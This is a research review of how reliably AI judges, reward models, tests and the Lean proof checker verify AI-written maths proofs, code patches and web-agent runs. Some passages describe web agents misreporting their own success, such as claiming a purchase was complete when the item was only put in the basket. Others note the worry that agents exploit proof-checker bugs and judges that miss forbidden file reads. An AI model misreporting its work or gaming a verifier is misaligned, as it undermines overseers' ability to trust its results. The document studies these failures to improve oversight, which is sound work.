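Accepting every correct answer would raise the limit on selected accuracy only to 68%, while catching 90% of errors instead of 80% would raise it to 79%. The limit is much lower on harder questions, at about 8% for the same verifier when the policy is right only 2% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the cap on short programming problems, using each problem's usual tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero if the penalty was high enough. Long searches do poorly because the problems that still lack an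 accepted program after many tries are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

This is consistent with the finding that stronger policies' errors are harder to catch, because weak models make far more errors. Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong ones from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. At those rates, if the tests passed every correct program and the two models were right 10% and 90% of the time (invented figures), 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

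Weaver can raise the cap, though not remove it, by picking the highest-scoring answer instead of any accepted answer. The limit is then the accuracy of the answers the judge scores highest, and drawing more samples can make the result worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports the same effect on code for many preference models as the number of answers rose to 32.

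### Where preference models still do as well or better

The clearest advantage of preference models is that they are cheaper to run. To rank ten answers, a preference model scores each one once, while an LLM judge that compares them in pairs makes 45 comparisons. JETTS found that LLM judges did much worse when they rated answers one at a time, because they gave top marks to too many. A developer who can afford only a small judge may therefore do better with a preference model, at least among the models available at the time of that study.

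Preference models also perform well on tasks with no correct answer for a verifier to check. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of about 16,000 votes by chatbot users, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 67.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also trained nine policies, each with a different preference model, and had users compare the results. A preference model's agreement with users' votes was a better predictor of how well its policy did than its accuracy at picking correct answers. This is unsurprising when the goal is users' approval, and it is little evidence of whether those policies were more often right.

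A numerical score also gives developers a threshold to adjust when the policy changes. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's errors than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. The comparison covered only two policies and one benchmark, so it is weak evidence that recalibration would work against much stronger models. Recalibration also requires a fresh set of the new policy's answers that are already known to be right or wrong.

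## Mathematics: final answers, written proofs and formal proofs

Mathematics has more problems with known answers than most fields, so researchers can test judges there fairly easily. The results depend heavily on what the judge has to check. Matching a final answer to a reference takes far less skill than following a written proof, and a program can check a formal proof without an AI judge.

### Final answers

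Even with a reference answer, a judge has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, studied this on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They first edited 647 problems by hand and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for marking against an exact answer, for example because a diagram was missing or the problem asked for a proof.

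Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the other 4,181 problems. Two judges then marked the answers against the same references: Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's makers had trained for the job, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general model. For all five models, the judges disagreed most on the hardest of the four difficulty tiers. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini also changed the ranking and put Gemini 3 Pro first.

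Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which judge was wrong. In 14 cases the benchmark was at fault. Among the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one easy case, it rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction was simplified. In a hard case, the reference was n(n+1)/3 rounded up and GPT-5's answer was a sum of n terms, and it took two mathematicians and a panel of language models to show that they were equal.

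Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers, and the 96.4% is a share of those disagreements. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge was wrong and GPT-5 mini was right on about 7% of all the answers. The two judges still gave GPT-5 nearly the same overall score, so Omni-Judge must have wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. The errors did not cancel out for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, whose scores differed substantially between the two judges.

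The audit shows that an older specialised judge did worse than a newer general one at matching answers to a reference. It doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's title, that benchmark scores stop rising once the model is smarter than the judge. GPT-5 mini is weaker than GPT-5, yet it was right in nearly all of the audited disagreements over GPT-5's answers. A judge with a reference only has to recognise a match, so it can be weaker than the model it judges. The mathematicians looked only at cases where the two judges disagreed, so the audit doesn't measure mistakes that both made.

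Errors in the answer key are a more convincing reason for scores to stall. Eleven of the 100 disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete reference. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs and omits others, including (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference. Omni-Judge accepted the solution, though for bad reasons. Judges that follow this instruction more closely will make the problem worse, and stronger policies will run into it more often.

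Both judges also penalized honest replies. The problems that the researchers had set aside included 61 with missing diagrams. On 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so a model that guessed would have done at least as well.

### Written proofs with a marking scheme

A correct final answer can follow from a bad argument, and many problems have no final answer. The mathematics pairs in JudgeBench, on which most judges did fairly well, test only whether the final answer is right. On the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 scored 75% on follow-up questions with final answers but fully solved only an estimated 49% of the main problems, which require a proof. Some of the follow-up questions may just be easier. A judge grading a proof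 has to follow the argument, and strong models' errors leave few surface signs.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench to measure how well AI judges grade proofs. It has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. When two or more experts graded the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The researchers then varied what the judges saw. The table gives the average distance, in points, between the judges' scores and the experts' scores.

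| Judge | Reference solution and marking scheme | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

The marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points, helped much more than a reference solution. Without either, o3 scored the worst proofs (those the experts gave 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average. It also gave good proofs lower marks than it did with both aids. A judge that can't identify the hard steps apparently can't assess how far a proof has got, so its marks bunch towards the middle.

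These results probably overstate how well the judges grade, because the experts had used the same marking schemes as the judges. o3 agreed less with the experts when Ma and colleagues gave it a newly generated scheme for the same problems. A language model wrote the original schemes too, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

The researchers also tested whether the marks were good enough to choose among proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts graded them all. The judge, called ProofGrader, took the median of five o3 gradings, each made with the reference solution and the marking scheme. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, while always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Proofs chosen by an o3 judge that could only mark them "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because it could not rank proofs with the same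 verdict.

Here o3 was judging its own work, so a judge can be useful without being stronger than the model it judges, at least if it has a trusted solution. Other models judged their own work less fairly. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, but scored o3's proofs with almost no bias.

### University and olympiad proofs

Judges did worse on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

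The researchers report a pass rate and an error detection rate for each of the seven judges. Together with the experts' pass rate, these determine how often each judge accepts a correct proof.

| Judge | Share of proofs passed | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs detected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 91% | 62% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 88% | 60% | 74% |
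| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 98% | 25% | 61% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It accepted 40% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, still accepted 38% of the flawed proofs.

Gonzalez and colleagues also report that judges were too generous in combinatorics and that some were too harsh in complex analysis. Some of this contrast would appear even if a judge passed correct and incorrect proofs at the same rates in every field, because the models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics and few in complex analysis. A judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's overall rates would pass 54% of proofs in a field where 30% are correct, which would make it look far too generous. It would look harsh in a field where 95% are correct, because it would pass only 88%.

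The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised proofs for relying on advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts had not used this rubric, so a judge that followed it should have agreed with them less. The correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, which suggests that the judge mostly kept applying its own standard. ProofBench's marking schemes may have helped more because they contain information about the solution, whereas this rubric only changed the standard for grading.

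In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and inserted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. The resulting set, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions that experts verified and graded. The paper measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so being off by four points counts 16 times as much as being off by one.

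The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. With only 48 solutions, chance could explain part of the gap between the experts and the best models with both aids, but the drop without the aids is harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model argue for every possible grade and then rate how fair each argument was, making more attempts for the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method needs a reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues point out that new theorems don't have one.

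### Evidence that small models can check proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports much better results from judges that had neither a reference nor a rubric. The researchers tested six models on three sets of human-graded olympiad proofs, including ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs scored from 0 to 7. In both of these sets, a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the three sets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

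For comparison, Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders who only had to mark each proof right or wrong. That figure is raw agreement on different proofs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best models seem fairly close to people on this task.

The small models fell behind the frontier models mainly because they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often. The two groups rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

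Judges commonly made two mistakes. The first was copying flawed reasoning, as described earlier, which led one judge to accept a proof that combined inequalities invalidly. The second was silently repairing the proof. One proof skipped part of a case analysis, and the judge invented the missing argument, then graded the proof as if it had included that argument. A knowledgeable judge may be especially prone to the second mistake because it can fill gaps that a less able reader would notice.

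The researchers used the habit of repairing proofs as a test, with a prompt that tells the judge to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed fixing. Their final method makes 12 calls to the same model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts, such as one that checks whether the conditions of each theorem hold. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls do. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. Running the best single prompt 12 times was less effective, as one would expect if repeated runs make the same mistakes.

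The small models still missed more errors than the best judge. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls accepted 14% of flawed proofs, nearly three times the 5% that GPT-5.2 accepted at high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort also accepted 14%.

That 5% is hard to reconcile with the 38% of flawed university proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted in QEDBench. One possible reason is that olympiad proofs are mostly self-contained, while a university proof may cite theorems and skip standard steps, so the judge has to decide which omissions matter. Some of QEDBench's proofs also come from stronger models than ProofBench's, which could make their errors harder to spot. The prompts and grading scales differed as well, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Until someone does, a judge's accuracy on olympiad proofs is weak evidence of its accuracy on other mathematics.

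### Research-level proofs

Judging which omissions are acceptable is harder in research, where experts leave out a great deal. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that language models tested on 21 proofs often mistook a field's unstated conventions for flaws. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which frontier models missed critical errors in advanced proofs.

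*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all wrong or incomplete. Each proof relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. In one, Gemini called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and validly derived a wrong answer from it. It cited no source for the statement, so checking citations would not have caught the error.

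An automated audit found such claims in four of the eight proofs. It searched for phrases such as "well-known" and passed only the matching sentences to a language model, which confirmed all five sentences it managed to assess. The misses therefore came from the word search and are weak evidence about the judge's ability. In most of them, the proof applied a genuine result in a setting where it doesn't hold, without using a phrase the search could catch.

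Experts do not always agree at this level either. Schmitt and colleagues examined a sample of *IMProofBench* answers that more than one mathematician had graded on a four-point scale. The graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing among the four scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

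### What Lean checks

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties because it spells out every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of checked mathematics called Mathlib.

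A small program called the kernel decides whether a Lean proof is valid. It applies fixed rules, so a stronger policy can't get a wrong proof accepted by making it more persuasive. The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

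The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. This works better than a panel of AI judges, whose errors overlap heavily. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

These tools had a major test on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected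 them.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a Lean file can add new axioms, so a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would also compile.

### What Lean leaves to people

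The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem written without accounting for this may be true in Lean for reasons unrelated to the intended mathematics. A statement can also be vacuously true because nothing satisfies its conditions.

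This was a minor problem for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Members of the community put that statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents such mistakes, because three papers picked at random would all lack code about 17% of the time.

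Having Lean code does not mean that a paper's main result is proved in Lean. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the conjecture was settled. In mid-November, nobody had yet run the full set of checks on the whole collection.

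Far more mathematics can now be formalised in Lean than a year ago. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation of ordinary proofs into formal ones brittle and extremely challenging. By September 2026, an internal Anthropic model had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers.

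As formalising becomes easier, learned judges will matter less for deciding whether a proof is valid and more for deciding whether a formal statement matches the original. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* found only a small gain from having a verifier choose among formal translations, which suggests that learned judges aren't especially good at this yet. People can often check the match themselves, because a statement is much shorter than its proof. Checking takes longer when a theorem depends on new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

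## Software and agent tasks

A test checks software mechanically by running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. It covers only the inputs someone thought to try, whereas a Lean proof covers every case of its statement. A judge that reads the code can consider other inputs and assess whether the design is sensible, but it has to predict what the program will do.

### Judging code by reading it

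*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges of code on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming contest problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and two test cases, each an input with its expected output, in 840. One answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong, according to the problem's tests or known outputs. The judges could not run any code. Each saw every pair in both orders, and random guessing would score 50%.

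| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught-70B (trained as a judge) | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| AceCodeRM-32B (preference model) | 58% | 52% | 57% |

Only the first three judges in the table reason at length before they answer. This reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large. Training a reasoning model to judge could make it worse. RM-R1-32B averaged 63% over the three tasks, while the model it was built from averaged 68%. Most judges did worst on test cases, probably because the judge has no code to read and must work out the right output from the problem alone.

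Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right program in 99% of easy pairs and 62% of hard ones. Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if many strong judges got it wrong, so some drop in accuracy was inevitable, and the gap is weak evidence of how judges perform on harder programming problems.

Swapping the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When 12 judges saw only the code, they were right on average for 79% of pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to coding style. The pairs with lower accuracy may instead have come from harder problems, because strong models fail mostly on hard ones. Either way, a judge's accuracy on one model's code is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's.

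Results for 2026 judges are mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, a test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, by contrast, focuses on errors that judges accept. Li had GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash read patches (proposed changes to a program's code) that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real software issues. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents. Li then repeated the test on the same issues with eight versions of a different agent system, OpenHands. The rank correlation between an agent's ability and the judges' acceptance of its failed patches averaged 0.94. This is the clearest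 sign in software that a fixed judge loses accuracy as the agents it judges improve. But tests that wrongly reject good patches could explain part of the pattern, as faulty answer keys could in mathematics.

A judge that only reads an answer can also miss faults that a simple program would catch. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge that had accepted only good answers when checked against human labels on 292 examples. The judge then accepted four of the five answers that failed a mechanical check of the code's structure. A few hundred examples may contain too few cases of a rare fault to show that a judge overlooks it.

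### What tests miss

The standard test of coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from open-source projects. An agent gets credit for an issue if its patch passes the project's tests. Other researchers have since written stricter tests, called SWE-ABS. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of the 14,446 passing patches from 39 agents fail the stricter tests.

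Stricter tests can introduce new errors by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write a project's tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that SWE-ABS had rejected, they judged eight to be correct. In seven of those cases, the test required a detail that the issue didn't mention, such as the name of a helper function.

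Maintainers of a project can still reject a patch that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgments. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project, and merging means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

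The reviewers also accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divided every merge rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without it, the difference was 35 points. The reviewers rejected some patches only for poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the issue. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could have achieved with a reviewer's comments.

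An earlier, smaller study found a wider gap on bigger tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. With a sample this small, the true share of mergeable patches could still be close to 20%. The human solutions to these tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

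Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to write down what maintainers want. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and they recruited maintainers of 36 projects to build 150 tasks with rubrics. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. One task is to add a single function through which the program sends all its warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. The patch failed the maintainer's rubric because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. A language model grades the code-quality criteria, and the announcement does not report how often that model agrees with the maintainers.

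Maintainers are an imperfect standard too. They rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, and they may also let faults through. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often wrote redundant code instead of reusing existing code, yet reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to their patches than to patches written by people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

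### Reviewers that can run code

A judge can both read code and test it. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a tool for building websites. The models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests. Every patch had passed the SWE-bench tests, but by the corrected labels 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

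| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Balanced accuracy, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 74% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | 69% |

Higher effort helped all three, but nearly all of Opus's gain came between low and medium. Opus also gave the same verdict both times on all 20 patches it reviewed twice at high effort, which suggests it has blind spots that repeated reviews would probably not fix. Still, if one patch in six is wrong, as among the passing Django patches, merging only what Opus accepts at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

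The reviewers' 45% to 51% looks much worse than the 3.5% for hardware designs. One likely reason is that the tests had already removed the patches with obvious bugs. Another is that some of the 55 patches may not be wrong. A Claude model examined the labels and found that the issue may not require the behaviour checked by the failing test for 32 of the patches, and clearly requires it for only six. Reviewers accepted wrong patches least often where the requirement was clear. The study is therefore weaker evidence of careless reviewing than its headline figure suggests. It better supports the conclusion that "correct" becomes hard to define once the obvious errors are gone.

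Knowing the official fix did not seem to help Opus judge patches. Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fix that were not in the issue, given only the issue's text. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that drew on its memory of the fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. Memory may not be the cause, because harder patches may have led Opus both to draw on its memory and to make mistakes.

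Models are further behind in matching human code reviewers, who comment on much more than bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight frontier models with the human reviewers of 350 pull requests. When shown only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems the reviewers had flagged. Another language model decided which comments matched, with a kappa of 0.75.

### Long agent runs

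An agent that books a trip or updates a company's records leaves no program to test. The judge gets a record of what the agent saw, thought and did, and has to decide whether the task succeeded.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs in which four models carried out tasks on websites, including shops, forums and office software. Experts marked each run as a success or a failure, and they agreed on 89.3% of the sample that two of them labelled. None of the 12 AI judges reached a precision of 70%, so over 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own mechanical rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had put the park's name in a full sentence.

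Precision depends on how often agents succeed, so it is a poor way to compare judges across tasks. The published success rates are detailed enough to work out both error rates for one judge, GPT-4o, on three of the five sets of tasks.

| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| Precision | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Successful runs accepted | 89% | 86% | 56% |
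| Failed runs rejected | 76% | 80% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 83% | 83% | 75% |

WorkArena++ consists of office tasks, each with several sub-tasks. Precision on these tasks was low mainly because successes were rare. GPT-4o rejected nearly all of the failures, but also almost half of the successes.

Lù and colleagues traced many wrong acceptances to judges relying on the agent's own account. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row but stated in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described the purchase as complete. Judges were even worse at detecting harm during a run. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for possible unintended side effects, it was right about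 7% of the time.

To test whether coding agents mislead judges in the same way, Li added the agent's final message to what the judge saw in a random selection of cases. The judges did not accept more failed patches when they saw the message, possibly because a judge of code sees the whole patch, while most of the web judges saw only the last page and had to rely on the agent for the rest.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests AI judges on finished websites. In each of 654 pairs, two different models built a site for the same request, and the judge picks the better site or calls a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert labels on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. Larger and newer models levelled off at about 70%, though none was newer than 2025. Reversing the order of the sites changed up to 17% of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

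The judges often failed to see that two designs did the same job. One rejected a page because a row for rating a "Demonstration" was labelled "Presentation", a difference the human graders accepted. The judges also struggled to tell whether a feature worked. On 502 such questions, GPT-4.1 read the code and recognised 90% of the working features, but it also approved many broken ones, so its precision was 72%. An agent that clicked through the pages had a precision of 82% but recognised only 70% of the working features, because it sometimes failed to operate a page and marked the feature as broken. Both answered 75% of the questions correctly.

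Two of the experts agreed on 65% of a sample of pairs without a rubric, and on 92% with one that broke each request into yes-or-no checks. Much of the difficulty in judging a website thus comes from deciding what the user wanted, for experts as well as AI judges.

Researchers have rarely measured how judges' accuracy changes with the number of steps in a run. GPT-4o's lower balanced accuracy on WorkArena++ fits the idea that longer tasks are harder to judge, but those tasks also differ in kind. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* offers a better clue. It compared judges' verdicts with labels from three people on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with the labels on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read files it shouldn't have. They struggled to say whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined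 result. The length of a run may therefore matter less than how much of it a judge has to consider to reach a verdict. A judge can find one forbidden command in a long record, although the judges that Dev and colleagues tested missed some planted violations of that kind.

### How far mechanical checks reach

For behaviour that someone has specified, software is arguably the best-protected field after formal mathematics. Tests require few resources, developers can add more whenever they find a gap, and a patch cannot pass them just by sounding persuasive. But Iyengar's results on short programs suggest that tests also catch a smaller share of errors as policies improve.

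The opposing view is that less of software work is checked as tasks grow longer and less specified. METR's two studies fit this view, since about half of the passing patches were acceptable on small tasks and none were on large ones. However, the studies used different models and reviewers. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, METR's findings imply that models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, or 8 minutes if it means producing a patch that could be merged.

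There is good evidence that tests leave out much of what maintainers care about, but much weaker evidence that they leave out more each year. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the result was only marginally significant. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Learned judges already assess some of what tests miss. FrontierCode uses a language model to judge code quality and to adapt some of its tests to each solution, so even its test results depend partly on a learned model. On the simulated customer-service tasks in Li's study, the mechanical check covers only the final state of a database. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised one agent's working habit, which the check ignores. Neither verdict is plainly wrong, since a company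 may care about both the outcome and how its agent treats customers.

Developers who use a judge to compare a new agent with the old one can't easily correct for the judge's errors. When Li adjusted judges' scores on coding tasks using the error rates measured on the agent's previous version, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Labelling a sample of both versions' work gave sound comparisons, but adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

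## Professional work and creative writing

A legal memo or a reply to a patient can't be checked by running tests, and two good lawyers may write quite different memos. Developers therefore ask experts to list what a good answer contains, then have an LLM judge check answers against the list.

### How rubric grading works

A well-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A judge reads the model's reply and marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is

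points for the criteria met / total of the positive points.

In a hypothetical case, a woman on a blood thinner writes that she has had a headache for three days and has been taking ibuprofen, and she asks what to do. Her question has no single right answer, but the rubric replaces it with four questions that a careful reader can answer one at a time.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
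| Warns that ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that call for emergency care | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks which blood thinner she takes | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Advises a higher dose of ibuprofen | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 75% | 100% |

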